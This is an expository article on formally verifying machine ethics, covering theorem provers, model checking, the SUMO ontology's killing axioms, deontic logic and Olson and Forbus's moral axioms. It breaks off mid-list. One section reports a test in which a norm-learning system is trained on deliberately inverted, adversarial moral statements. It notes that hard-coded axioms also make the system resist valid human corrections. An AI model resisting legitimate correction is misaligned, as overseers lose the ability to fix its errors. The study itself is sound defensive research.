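# Formal verification of machine ethics: proving that agents avoid actions with harmful consequences

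## What it means to prove that a machine acts ethically

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computer systems that take right and wrong into account when they choose what to do. In one branch of the field, engineers write logical formulas that state what a system knows about the world and which harms it must not cause. A program then determines whether it follows from these formulas that a particular action, such as a robot's movement or an answer to a user's question, would cause a forbidden harm. If so, the program can produce a proof, a chain of small steps that a person or another program can check, and the system drops the action.

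A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Here the premises are in a knowledge base, the facts and rules from which the system draws its conclusions. If the knowledge base doesn't record that a certain tablet contains penicillin, a robot may give it to an allergic patient despite any proof that the robot acts ethically.

### Machines that reason about right and wrong

Many machines have moral effects without doing any moral reasoning. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher Moor calls a machine an ethical impact agent if its actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended this. An example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design. A cash machine checks the balance before it pays out, and a cockpit alarm sounds when the ground is near, but neither contains any ethical principles.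 An explicit ethical agent has general rules of conduct and applies them to the situation at hand. A full ethical agent makes moral judgements too, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

These proofs concern explicit agents, though the border between explicit and implicit agents is somewhat vague. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the two may sometimes differ only in degree, and Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, note that the categories still have no agreed formal definition. This is only a limited problem for verification, because engineers can also prove properties of implicit agents such as cash machines. Explicit agents also reason morally while they are running, about cases their designers never listed. Dennis and Fisher (2024),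 in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give this as the reason for building them, because designers cannot settle the ethics of every possible action in advance when the environment changes. Since explicit agents are not full moral agents, the people who develop or deploy them have to make sure that their reasoning is ethical.

The rules can come from people or from data. In the top-down approach, as *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning* (Dennis and Perea del Olmo, 2021) describes it, people turn a philosophical theory into a procedure. In the bottom-up approach, a program learns ethical behaviour from observation. Written rules are much easier to verify because researchers have spent decades proving things about programs that manipulate symbols. A trained model stores what it has learned in numerical weights, so it has no explicit rule that a proof could use as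 a premise. Dennis and Fisher note that verification of such systems yields probabilistic results under rather strong assumptions, and they thought in 2024 that formal verification of purely learned ethics might still be out of reach, which leaves testing. Mixed designs that learn from data but store what they learn as explicit rules are easier to verify, because the older methods apply to them.

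Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, two of Nallur's co-authors, go further and claim that machine learning alone cannot automate ethics. They argue that ethical principles are declarative statements, which statistical learning cannot express. This claim looks too strong, because a trained system might well meet a standard that appears nowhere inside it. Their argument does show that nobody can check a system against an unstated standard.

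### A small proof

Suppose a hospital robot hands out medicine, and its knowledge base contains four lines:

1. Contains(tablet, penicillin)
2. Allergic(anna, penicillin)
3. For all x, y and z: if Contains(x, z) and Allergic(y, z), then Harms(x, y)
4. For all x and y: if Harms(x, y), then Forbidden(give x to y)

Lines 1 and 2 are facts, and lines 3 and 4 are if-then rules. The letters x, y and z are variables that can stand for any particular thing, so line 3 covers every medicine and every patient, including patients who arrive long after the engineers have finished their work.

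To prove that the robot must not give Anna the tablet, we replace x with the tablet, y with Anna and z with penicillin in line 3. The if-part then matches lines 1 and 2, so the then-part, Harms(tablet, anna), holds. From this, line 4 gives Forbidden(give tablet to anna). Both steps use modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from P and "if P then Q".

A question can also contain a variable. Dennis and Perea del Olmo wrote a few pandemic rules in the programming language Prolog and asked for every X that one unvaccinated woman ought to do. The program returned a list: get vaccinated, wear a face mask, stay away from work, and stay away from the pub.

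A system of proof is sound if its steps, such as modus ponens, never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A sound system can still reach a false conclusion if a premise is false. If the pharmacy has mislabelled the tablet, every step of the proof about Anna is still correct, but its conclusion may be wrong.

Consistency, on the other hand, concerns the premises. A knowledge base is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Suppose someone adds the rule that giving patients what a doctor has prescribed is never forbidden, and a doctor has prescribed Anna the tablet. It then follows that giving it to her is both forbidden and not forbidden. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Since giving the tablet is forbidden, it is true that either giving the tablet is forbidden or the robot may set fire to the ward. But giving the tablet is not forbidden, so the robot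 may set fire to the ward. In the same way, the system can prove that any action is permissible and that any action is forbidden.

Sometimes no proof exists. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) explain in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* that one can show this by finding a counter-model, a situation in which all the premises hold but the conclusion does not. Without line 2, a world where Anna tolerates penicillin is a counter-model to the claim that the tablet harms her. But a world where she is allergic fits the remaining lines equally well, so the robot can prove neither that the tablet harms her nor that it does not, and the designers have to pick a default. If the robot holds back only when it can prove harm, it will hand over the tablet. If it does only what it can prove permissible, it will withhold the tablet, along with many harmless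 ones.

### Theorem provers and model checkers

For a large knowledge base, people use a theorem prover to do these proofs. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a statement from given premises, as in Anna's case. Engineers can also use it on a whole system. They describe the system's behaviour in a formula S and the requirement in a formula R, then look for a proof of "if S, then R". This is one form of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a description of a system satisfies a stated property.

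Model checking is another form. Here a program examines every possible run of a model of the system. Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of lecture slides, use a toy program to explain the idea. The program picks a number from 1 to 4 at random. As long as the number is not 2, the program adds 1 if the number is too small and subtracts 1 if it is too large. The requirement is that the number is 2 at some point. There are only four runs:

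- 2
- 1, 2
- 3, 2
- 4, 3, 2

The model checker searches for a run in which the number never reaches 2. It finds none, so the requirement holds. If the requirement were that the number is never 3, the checker would return the run "3, 2" as a counterexample, which the engineer could use to locate the fault. Real programs have far more states than this, and Fisher and Dennis report that their checker for agent programs took minutes or hours to complete a verification.

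### From Asimov's laws to proofs of permissibility

The idea of a machine that consults rules before it acts came from fiction. Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) introduced three laws. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. It must also obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to* describes how these rules go wrong in the story itself. A robot is ordered to fetch selenium from a place with dangerous gas. It retreats from the danger, then turns back to obey the order as the danger lessens, and ends up walking in circles until its minders trigger the First Law by risking their own lives. Moor adds that a robot that applied the First Law thoroughly might roam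 the world preventing harm, or meddle in its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, asked computer scientists to produce a First Law that would work in software. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They considered making the agent prove that each action is harmless before taking it, but called this approach elegant and computationally intractable, and chose a much weaker one. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false, for instance that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The planning program checks the effects of each new step it considers against every constraint. If the step would delete a file without a copy, the planner must add a step that archives the file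 or look for another plan. These constraints outrank human orders, which in turn outrank a milder "restore" constraint that requires the agent to tidy up after itself.

The design ensures that "dont-disturb" constraints never contradict one another, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. It achieves this by leaving out the half of Asimov's law that forbids allowing harm through inaction, which Weld and Etzioni considered very hard to formalise. They also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects, none of which is true for a hospital robot.

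Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello took up the more ambitious option in 2005 and 2006. They proposed that robots should perform only those actions that a program can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen (a logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden). If the program produces no answer, the robot stops and consults people. They prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every trial so far and still fail the next one. Moor would rather judge robots as we judge human decision-makers, by comparing their decisions with ours and asking for their reasons. Bringsjord and colleagues are right that such evidence never guarantees ethical behavior, though it can reveal bad premises that a proof would assume to be true.

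In a worked example by Bringsjord and colleagues, two robots look after two patients in intensive care. One robot could switch off a patient's life support to provide organs for five other people. The other could delay a costly painkiller to save the hospital money. The researchers wrote four candidate ethical codes as formulas and checked which ones imply the best outcome, in which neither robot takes these actions. Only one code does, and only with the further assumption that the robots carry out their strictest obligations.

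### Three claims behind "proved ethical"

A rival code in the same example obliges the first robot to end the patient's life, and a theorem prover correctly derives the obligation to kill from that code. So it is useful to ask what people mean when they say that a machine's conduct is proved ethical. They may mean that a certain act is harmful (or harmless) according to the knowledge base, that a program always obeys its rules, or that the rules are the right ones.

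Anna's tablet illustrates the claim about a single act. That claim depends on every fact and rule in the proof being correct, and on nothing important being left out. Writing in 2009, Moor thought the most serious objection to the whole enterprise was that ethics relies heavily on common-sense knowledge, much of which computers lacked.

The claim that a program always obeys its rules covers every decision it can make. Dennis, Fisher and their co-workers have used model checking to prove such claims for a robot that follows Asimov's laws and for an uncrewed aircraft in an emergency. These proofs are worth doing because the code is fragile. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes another robot with Asimov's laws, whose priorities a single typing error could have reversed. Fisher and Dennis limit their verification to what the system chooses to do given its beliefs.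 They do not verify how its actions affect the world, so a robot with a broken sensor can still run someone over while obeying all its rules.

Checking that the rules are the ones people wanted is called validation. Dennis and Fisher separate this from verification, and no proof can settle it. They argue that the common approach of having the people affected read and approve the rules is insufficient, citing a smart home they helped to program. The house was meant to switch on the lights and evacuate everyone if a fire broke out at night. Its builders gave the occupants' safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because of the electricity used. They also adopted a respectable moral principle, that a bad effect must never be the means to a good one. But people need light to find their way out in the dark, so turning on the lights was a very slightly bad means to a good end.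 The principle therefore prohibited it, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

Each line of that model looks harmless, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. The fault appears when someone specifies that the house must always evacuate in a fire and has a model checker try every combination of background conditions. A formal tool can help with validation in this way, but people still have to supply the scenario and the right answer. The answer is obvious for the smart home, but people disagree about well-known dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Nallur found in a survey that builders still use such dilemmas as their main test because there is no agreed objective one.

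The builders of the smart home also disagreed about how to repair it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards keeping the moral principle unchanged and describing electricity use as something the burning lights cause, rather than a feature of them. Electricity use is then no longer on the causal path to the evacuation, so the principle allows the evacuation to go ahead.

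## Deriving harm from class hierarchies and rules about consequences

The rule in the proof about Anna's tablet covers every medicine and every allergy, but no other dangers. A hospital robot can also scald or trip people, and a program that answers questions could recommend almost anything. Engineers cannot write a separate rule for each danger, so they write general rules about kinds of things and what they cause. A theorem prover then combines these rules into a proof about the specific case.

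### Subclass rules and consequence rules

Many of these general rules belong to an ontology, a knowledge base that organizes concepts into classes and subclasses and includes rules that relate them. A class is a kind of thing, such as dogs or kicks, and an instance is a particular member of a class, such as a dog called Rex or a single kick.

A subclass rule states that everything in one class also belongs to a wider class. If C is the narrower class and D the wider one, the rule has this form:

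- For all x: if C(x), then D(x)

For example, if every kick is a physical contact and every physical contact is an event, then every kick is an event. A prover can repeat this inference through every layer of the ontology.

A consequence rule states that an action or event of one kind brings about, or may bring about, an outcome of another kind. In its strict form, it introduces a second event:

- For all x: if C(x), then there is a y such that E(y) and Causes(x, y)

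If someone drops a wine glass on a stone floor, the glass breaks. A drop is not a kind of breakage, so a subclass rule can't express this. Many harms follow only some of the time, and for these there is a weaker form:

- For all x: if C(x), then MayCause(x, E)

Here MayCause(x, E) means that x may bring about an outcome of kind E.

Subclass rules extend consequence rules to cases they don't name. If running a combustion engine emits carbon monoxide, so does running a petrol lawnmower, because its engine is a combustion engine. Similarly, if an event causes a fracture, it causes an injury, because every fracture is an injury.

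Chaining two "may" rules is riskier, because the conclusion can be false even when both rules are true. A candle gives off a little carbon monoxide, and breathing carbon monoxide may kill, but a candle on a dinner table doesn't kill anyone because the dose is too small. The rules therefore have to include the conditions that make the gas deadly, such as a large dose or a lack of fresh air.

### A generator in a closed garage

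The following example is an invented illustration. During a power cut, a user asks a chatbot how to keep the fridge running. The chatbot drafts an answer that tells the user to run a petrol generator in the garage with the door shut. Before the user sees the answer, another program translates it into facts and gives them to a theorem prover, together with some general rules:

1. Recommends(answer, run)
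2. Operates(run, gen)
3. PetrolGenerator(gen)
4. TakesPlaceIn(run, garage)
5. ClosedRoom(garage)
6. For all x: if PetrolGenerator(x), then PetrolEngine(x)
7. For all x: if PetrolEngine(x), then CombustionEngine(x)
8. For all a and x: if Operates(a, x) and CombustionEngine(x), then Emits(a, carbon monoxide)
9. For all a and r: if Emits(a, carbon monoxide), TakesPlaceIn(a, r) and ClosedRoom(r), then MayCause(a, poisoning)
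10. For all a: if MayCause(a, poisoning), then MayCause(a, death)

Lines 1 to 5 are facts, lines 6 and 7 are subclass rules, and lines 8 to 10 are consequence rules. "Run" stands for the action the answer recommends, and "gen" for the generator. "Poisoning" means someone in the room inhaling a dangerous amount of the gas.

The proof takes five steps, each of them modus ponens:

- The generator is a petrol engine (from lines 3 and 6).
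- It is therefore a combustion engine (line 7).
- Since the action consists in operating it, the action emits carbon monoxide (lines 2 and 8).
- The action takes place in a closed room, so someone inside may inhale the gas (lines 4, 5 and 9).
- The action may therefore cause death (line 10).

Some of these premises need refining. Strictly speaking, a generator contains an engine rather than being one, so a careful ontology would treat the engine as a part. Line 8 is also too broad, because an engine that burns pure hydrogen has no carbon in its fuel. An engineer could fix this by restricting the rule to engines that burn carbon-based fuels and adding a subclass rule that places petrol engines in that class. The proof would still work.

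A single rule could replace lines 6 to 10: running a petrol generator in a closed room may cause death. Slides on the SUMO ontology (discussed below) from TPTP, an online library of test problems for theorem provers, distinguish quick and dirty "shallow" encoding from slow and clean "deep" encoding. The single rule is shallow and works only for petrol generators. The longer chain also covers a diesel pump in a cellar, once someone has added that diesel engines are combustion engines and that the cellar is a closed room. But a deep encoding has more premises, any of which could be wrong.

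Whoever writes the rules about what "may" cause death also has to decide how likely a death must be before it deserves a rule, and the proof takes that decision as given. Driving to the supermarket or eating a peanut may cause death. If the knowledge base had a rule for every such remote possibility, the prover could show that almost any advice may be deadly.

### From a harmful action to a harmful answer

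So far, the proof is about running a generator. An answer is a piece of text and emits no gas. A person has to read it, believe it and pull the starter cord before anything happens. Lines 1 to 10 therefore imply that the action may kill someone, but they don't imply anything bad about the answer. To get there, the designers need one more rule:

11. For all s and a: if Recommends(s, a) and MayCause(a, death), then Harmful(s)

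Together with line 1, this gives Harmful(answer), so the system can withhold the answer. The designers chose to define "harmful" in this rule as recommending an action that may cause death, so an answer counts as harmful even if no one follows its advice.

They could instead write a consequence rule saying that an answer recommending an action may cause whatever the action may cause, because a reader may carry it out. The answer would then be a possible cause of death. This rule is harder to defend than the definition because its truth depends on how readers behave. A reader who knows about carbon monoxide will ignore the advice, while another will follow it. The definition is enough to stop the answer.

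Both versions depend on the translation program applying the predicate "Recommends" correctly. An answer that warns the user never to run a generator in a garage mentions the same action as an answer that recommends it. If the program translated the warning as line 1, the system would prove that good safety advice is harmful.

### Killing and death in SUMO

Engineers can base such rules on the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), a large public ontology that a working group created by merging several older ones. It has an upper layer of very general concepts, a middle layer, and separate ontologies for subjects such as transportation and weapons of mass destruction, as described in TPTP's *SUMO*.

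The whole structure depends on subclass rules. In SUMO's source file, one class is a subclass of another if and only if every instance of the first is also an instance of the second. Similarly, if one relation is a "subrelation" of another, then whenever the narrower one holds between two things, so does the wider one. For example, if Ruth is Tom's mother, she is also his parent.

Killing has a place in this hierarchy. In SUMO's *Killing*, an entry from 2001, killing is a kind of destruction, which is a kind of process. The entry describes it as the kind of destruction in which "the death of an Organism is caused by an Organism". Two axioms (statements that the ontology takes as true without proof) make this more precise. Under one of them, the agent who kills and the patient who gets killed are both organisms. The if-part of the other axiom is:

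`(instance ?KILL Killing)` and `(patient ?KILL ?PATIENT)`

Words with a question mark are variables, so this means that some event is a killing and that somebody or something, the patient, undergoes it. The then-part is that the patient is alive immediately before the event and dead immediately after it. This axiom is still in a later version of SUMO on its website, Ontology Portal.

If an event is already classified as a killing, a prover can use these axioms to derive that the patient is dead afterwards. But it can't use them to derive that running a generator in a closed garage kills anyone. That requires consequence rules such as lines 8 to 10, and without such rules an ontology may be useless for spotting deadly advice, even if its account of killing is excellent.

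The axiom about organisms implies that the agent of any killing is an organism. If we add the premise that robots are not organisms, a theorem prover can show that no robot ever kills anyone, so a ban on killing would never stop a robot. But the ban would stop a person from weeding the garden or swatting a mosquito, because weeds and mosquitoes are organisms. The axioms are a reasonable description of what people usually mean by killing, but anyone who wants to use them in a moral rule has to change who counts as an agent and who counts as a victim.

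Subclasses inherit all the axioms of the classes above them, including axioms that fit them badly. According to SUMO's *Killing comparison table*, a process is a destruction if and only if something that undergoes it exists just before it but not just after. Since killing is a kind of destruction, the patient of a killing should no longer exist, yet under the killing axiom the same patient is dead. Under SUMO's more careful axiom about death, a death leaves behind remains, and the remains, rather than the patient, are dead.

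Ontology Portal's *Death* gives a circular description of death, "The Process of dying", so a program relies on the axioms and on a list of English words that SUMO links to the concept. The list includes "drown", "casualty" and "kick the bucket", which are useful for screening answers for danger. It also includes "madly", which could cause the program to flag a harmless request, such as one for help with a love letter.

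### Organ transplants under three moral theories

None of these axioms state that killing is wrong. In *Formalization of Ethical Theory*, Goertzel, writing as zariuq (2022), set out to add moral theories to SUMO. He presented part of the work as a project proposal at a conference on artificial intelligence and theorem proving. He chose SUMO because its logic is fairly simple and it already had over 20,000 concepts and 80,000 statements about the world.

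His test case is a well-known dilemma in which a surgeon could save five dying patients by taking the organs of a healthy one. Goertzel reduced it to one dying and one healthy patient, since the moral problem remains. He then wrote a small set of rules for each of three moral theories and produced a proof from each set:

- Under deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, the surgery happens if the healthy patient has given informed consent.
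- Under virtue ethics, which starts from good character, it happens if the patient has consented and the surgeon is practically wise.
- Under utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, it happens if and only if utility is greater after the surgery than before.

The deontological rule contains "if" rather than "if and only if". The rule therefore implies nothing when there is no consent, so the prover can't show that taking the organ would be wrong. This is a serious gap, because surgery without consent is what makes the case a dilemma.

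The proofs also make very little use of the class hierarchy. Goertzel wanted to include the fact that healthy primates have two kidneys, so that a prover could derive that a donor survives losing one, but he ran out of time. The only subclass rule he reports for the scenario is that an organ transplant is a kind of surgery. The proofs therefore apply moral rules to a surgery without first deriving what it does to the donor.

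All three conclusions are that the surgeon will perform the surgery, although Goertzel wanted to conclude that the surgeon is permitted to perform it. SUMO's language can express permission, but the theorem prover he used, Vampire, takes input in a different format, and the permission is lost when the statements are translated.

The difficulty arises because Vampire works mainly in first-order logic, where predicates apply to things, as Allergic applies to Anna and penicillin. Permission is a modal operator, which applies to a whole statement, as in "it is permitted *that the surgeon operates*". SUMO has other expressions that apply to statements. In one axiom on Ontology Portal, the agent of a suicide bombing believes *that he or she will be dead afterwards*. Even the killing axiom applies an operator to the statement "the patient is dead" to place it at a certain time.

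There are partial remedies. In an export of SUMO for theorem provers, Articulate Software (2010) commented out the lines that first-order logic can't handle, so that provers skip them. Adimen-SUMO is a first-order version that researchers rebuilt from 88 per cent of the original. Engineers can also treat an action as a thing and attach a predicate to it, as in the line Forbidden(give x to y) in the proof about Anna. This is enough for simple bans, but the predicate has no logical rules unless someone writes them.

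Without a notion of permission, a formalization makes unethical acts impossible. For example, Goertzel's utilitarian rule implies that a surgeon doesn't perform an operation that lowers utility. If we add the fact that a surgeon did perform one, we get a contradiction instead of the conclusion that the surgeon did something wrong.

Goertzel calls the project a minimal proof of concept, which seems fair. His first draft also sketched the Golden Rule and a prohibition on killing. Writing it convinced him that the definitions should start from a "choice point", a moment when an agent has several options, because people usually judge an act against its alternatives. *A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology*, which covers utilitarianism and the Golden Rule in a different ontology language, likewise represents the choices people face as well as the rules they follow.

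### Why kicking a dog is impermissible

*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) describes a working system that infers that an action is prohibited from the harm it does. Olson and Forbus were concerned about machines that learn norms from what people tell them, because such a machine will adopt the norm that stealing is fine if enough people tell it so.

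Their system stores each norm as a record with a behaviour, a context and a verdict of "obligatory", "optional" or "impermissible". For example, one record has smoking as the behaviour, being in a house as the context and "impermissible" as the verdict. The system learns norms by pooling the statements it receives. It calculates lower and upper limits for how strongly the evidence supports a verdict, and adopts the verdict as a belief if their average is at least 0.9.

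Olson and Forbus then added five moral axioms, which the system treats as knowledge rather than belief. It is impermissible to harm an agent, to hinder someone's freedom, to hinder access to resources or to be unfair, and it is obligatory to help an agent. Each axiom has an empty context, so it applies everywhere. If the system can derive a verdict from an axiom, it adopts that verdict and ignores what people have told it. If it can't, it follows what people believe.

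To find out whether an act falls under an axiom, the system uses NextKB, a large ontology with a structure similar to SUMO's. Suppose someone asks for its verdict on kicking a dog. It first creates an imaginary case with a particular act, a particular dog and a particular kicker:

- act-1 is a kicking
- agent-1 did act-1
- dog-1 is a dog
- dog-1 is the object harmed in act-1

The system then tries to prove that this case fits the axiom against harm. To do so, it must show that someone is actively involved in an act and that the act harms an agent. The first part follows because "did" is a subrelation of "is actively involved in". For the second part, the system finds in its ontology that dogs are agents, that kicking an agent is a kind of kicking someone, and that kicking someone is a kind of harming someone, so anyone who kicks a dog harms an agent.

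It still needs a rule that passes the prohibition from harming down to kicking. Olson and Forbus base theirs on a principle of deontic logic called inheritance: if x implies y, and x is obligatory, then y is obligatory. They also use the fact that an act is impermissible exactly when it is obligatory not to do it. The rule follows in a few steps:

1. Kicking the dog implies harming an agent.
2. So not harming any agent implies not kicking the dog.
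3. Harming an agent is impermissible, so not harming any agent is obligatory.
4. By inheritance, not kicking the dog is obligatory.
5. So kicking the dog is impermissible.

In general, if a kind of act is impermissible, so is every more specific kind of act, in every more specific context. For example, if harming an agent is always impermissible, then kicking a dog at night in the rain is impermissible too. This inheritance produces known paradoxes. Olson and Forbus avoid one of them by keeping the circumstances of an act separate from the act itself.

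The proof about the dog uses no consequence rules. The ontology classifies kicking someone as a kind of harming, so the system never evaluates what the kick does to the dog. The fourth line of the imaginary case also describes the dog as the object harmed before the proof begins. The prover infers that the kick is prohibited because it is a harm, but much of the step from kick to harm is already in the description.

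### A test with inverted moral training

Olson and Forbus tested the system with a task from developmental psychology. Psychologists tell children about someone who hits his brother, or about a boy who enters the girls' bathroom, and ask whether this would be all right if an authority allowed it. People tend to say that hitting, which breaks a moral norm, would still be wrong, but that using the other bathroom, which breaks a convention, could become acceptable if the rules changed.

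Olson and Forbus collected 133 descriptions of such acts from earlier studies, 109 of them distinct (34 moral cases and 75 conventions). They then flipped the verdicts to create the "Inverted World", where people say you should hit others, talk back to your teacher and eat with your fingers. They trained the system on these statements, once with the moral axioms and once without, and asked it about each act.

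An ideal system would reject the inverted morals but accept the inverted conventions, since there is nothing wrong with eating with your fingers in a place where everyone does so. The results were as follows:

| Correct answers after inverted training | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases that fall under a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral cases that fall under an obligation | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
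| All moral cases | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The zeros are expected, because a system that accepts whatever people tell it will get every moral case wrong if they tell it the opposite of the truth. The axioms protected the system from this false training completely in one group of moral cases but hardly at all in the other. With ordinary training, both versions answered every question correctly.

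Olson and Forbus trace this difference to the logic. A prohibition on harming covers every way of harming, so it passes down to kicking, hitting and stabbing. An obligation to help requires only that you help somehow, which you can do without sharing your lunch. Obligations pass *up* the hierarchy instead. If you ought to help, and helping is a kind of social action, then you ought to perform a social action. That conclusion is true, but the system can't use it to determine whether to help an injured person, so when people in the Inverted World say that you should not, the system believes them.

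Passing obligations down the class hierarchy as well would not work, because everyone would then have to help in every possible way at once. Olson and Forbus compare the asymmetry to Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which specify exactly what to do or avoid, and imperfect duties, which leave room for judgement about when and how to act. They suggest writing narrower obligations, such as donating once a year.

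They also suggest that the system could work out the consequences of failing to help. If failing to share food hinders another person's freedom, it would fall under a prohibition, and prohibitions pass easily from a class to its subclasses. This looks more promising than a long list of narrow obligations, but it needs rules about the consequences of not acting. Weld and Etzioni left harm through inaction out of their First Law because they found it so hard to formalise.

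The one mistake about conventions concerned talking back to a teacher. The system found a connection between talking back and harm in its ontology, so it judged talking back impermissible, contrary to its training. The error came from a link someone had placed in the ontology that was too loose for this purpose, not from the axiom against harm. Such errors are hard to correct from outside because the system gives its axioms priority over anything people tell it, which protects it against malicious instruction but also makes it resist valid corrections.

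The system also had to give reasons for its verdicts. It judged 28 moral cases correctly, and in 26 of them it cited the axiom that Olson and Forbus expected. In the other two, it cited a different one. For instance, it classed coercing someone with a gun as harm rather than as a restriction of freedom, which is understandable and arguably just as good an answer.

Olson and Forbus prepared much of this test by hand. They added concepts that the axioms needed but NextKB lacked. They chose the label that fitted their axioms when the earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional. They also assigned each case its expected reason and translated the sentences into logic with a program that needed human help. For example, the case "Bob hit Jill" supplied the inverted norm "You should hit people". The logical version of this norm represents the hitting as an event that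 causes damage and a person as the object harmed, so it isn't hard to prove that hitting people harms them. The perfect score on prohibitions therefore shows that a prohibition applies to the right acts once the links are in place, but not how often the links would be there for acts that nobody had prepared.

### Changes in Olson's thesis

*A Formal Theory of Norms*, a dissertation by Olson (2025), describes the test again two years later, with more detail about the preparation. The system drew on 17 sections of NextKB, including one on causality and one on human social life, and Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules. Under one of these rules, banishing someone because of a disability is discrimination. There are now seven axioms instead of five, and the new ones prohibit lying and breaking an agreement. The scores are unchanged, including the single success among the seven obligations.

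Olson also argues for the axioms philosophically. A machine that learns from its teachers that harming people is wrong has a true belief, but only by luck, since it would have believed the opposite if pranksters had taught it. Olson argues that a machine that derives the verdict from an axiom doesn't depend on this luck. One objection is that the axioms come from people too, so the machine is still lucky if those people are right. Olson replies that a few very abstract axioms depend less on a particular society's outlook than thousands of concrete judgements do, but concedes that this may not fully answer the objection. The reply has some force for the axiom against harm, but less for the many links between that axiom and particular acts, as the case of the teacher illustrates.

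Olson is also more cautious in the thesis about what the proofs deliver. Surgery on a willing patient involves cutting into a body, so it inherits the prohibition on harm. In 2023, Olson and Forbus argued that the resulting clash with the duty to cure is useful because it alerts people to a dilemma. Olson repeats this argument in the thesis, but also suggests that the system should perhaps generate reasons for and against an act and leave the final judgement to a human. This seems wiser, because the bodily harm is a good reason for caution even though it is false that the operation is impermissible.

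Drunk driving is the thesis's main example of how moral verdicts depend on facts about the world. Olson combines the axiom against harm with the premise that driving drunk implies harming to derive that driving drunk is impermissible. The axiom stays the same in every society, but the premise could change, as in a video game where nobody gets hurt. Separating the two is attractive because people who agree that harm is wrong can settle some of their moral disagreements by looking at the evidence.

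But the premise makes drunk driving a subclass of harming, which implies that every instance of drunk driving is an act of harming. Olson explains that drunk driving has a high probability of causing death and destruction, and many drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. The accurate premise is the consequence rule that driving drunk may cause harm. The prohibition does not follow from this rule, because none of the seven axioms forbids an act that only may cause harm.

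## How a ban on causing death is written in logic

Olson's axioms lack the rule "do not perform an action that may cause death." The rule is easy to state in English, but to write it in logic, engineers have to decide what almost every word in it means.

If "death" means the death of any organism, the ban covers antibiotics, which kill bacteria. If it means only human death, the ban still covers fertility treatment, because everyone born as a result will eventually die. The engineers presumably mean that someone dies sooner than they otherwise would have. "An action" could be a single car journey or a lifetime of driving, and "perform" may or may not include standing by while somebody drowns. "Cause" needs a test for causation, which is a separate problem, so the formulas below treat it as an undefined term. The remaining words to interpret are "do not" and "may".

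### Three ways to write "do not"

The simplest version is an if-then rule that attaches a label to an action:

- For all a: if MayCause(a, death), then Forbidden(a)

The rule about Anna's tablet had this form. If another rule labels the same action "Obligatory", the two rules don't contradict each other until someone adds a rule that no action is both "Obligatory" and "Forbidden". Someone also has to write the software that looks up the labels and drops the forbidden actions.

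The second version uses an operator of standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation. Here O(p) means that it is obligatory that p, where p is a whole statement. Logicians define the other notions from this one: p is impermissible if O(not p), and permissible if it is not the case that O(not p). The ban becomes:

- For all a: if MayCause(a, death), then O(the robot does not do a)

Strictly speaking, standard deontic logic has no "for all", so this formula borrows it from first-order logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists three principles for O, on top of ordinary logic:

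1. If O(if p, then q) and O(p), then O(q).
2. If O(p), then not O(not p).
3. If logic alone proves p, then O(p).

Principle 2 excludes conflicting duties, so a prover can find a clash that it would miss if it had only the labels. Principles 1 and 3 together give inheritance, which extended the prohibition on harming to kicking a dog. If logic alone proves "if p, then q", principle 3 makes this whole statement obligatory, and by principle 1, O(p) then implies O(q).

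Logicians explain O with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. At least one of these worlds is acceptable. A statement is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world, and permissible if it is true in at least one. The actual world need not be acceptable, so O(p) does not imply p. If a robot kills someone, the knowledge base can therefore record without contradiction that the robot broke the rule. In Goertzel's formalization, a wrongful operation produced a contradiction.

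However, "it ought to be the case that the patient lives" does not make anyone responsible for keeping the patient alive. Bringsjord and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that standard deontic logic cannot represent agents or their actions. For their hospital robots, they instead used a logic with an operator for "this agent ought to see to it that".

The third version removes actions from the set the machine can choose from, without using obligation. Blackson (2019), in *Prohibitions in Machines Ethics*, imagines a machine on a bridge above a railway track, where a train is about to kill five people. The machine's goal is to respond to the danger. Under its rules, it can respond by ignoring the danger or by saving the people, and it can save them by throwing the person next to it onto the track. It therefore has two plans, ignoring and throwing. The prohibition reads: "If I kill a human and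 the human is an innocent bystander, then false." When the machine works out the consequences of throwing, it finds that the conditions of this rule are met, so the plan leads to a contradiction and the machine discards it.

To do this, the machine needs a consequence rule that throwing someone in front of a train kills them. Blackson lists no such rule among the beliefs, and without it the machine would reject neither plan.

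A constraint of this kind suits a machine choosing between plans, but not one that has to deal with a killing that has already happened. If the machine adds the killing to its knowledge base, the knowledge base implies "false", whatever the machine plans to do next.

### Three readings of "may"

All three versions leave open when an action *may* cause death. There are at least three answers:

- The knowledge base does not prove that the action won't cause death.
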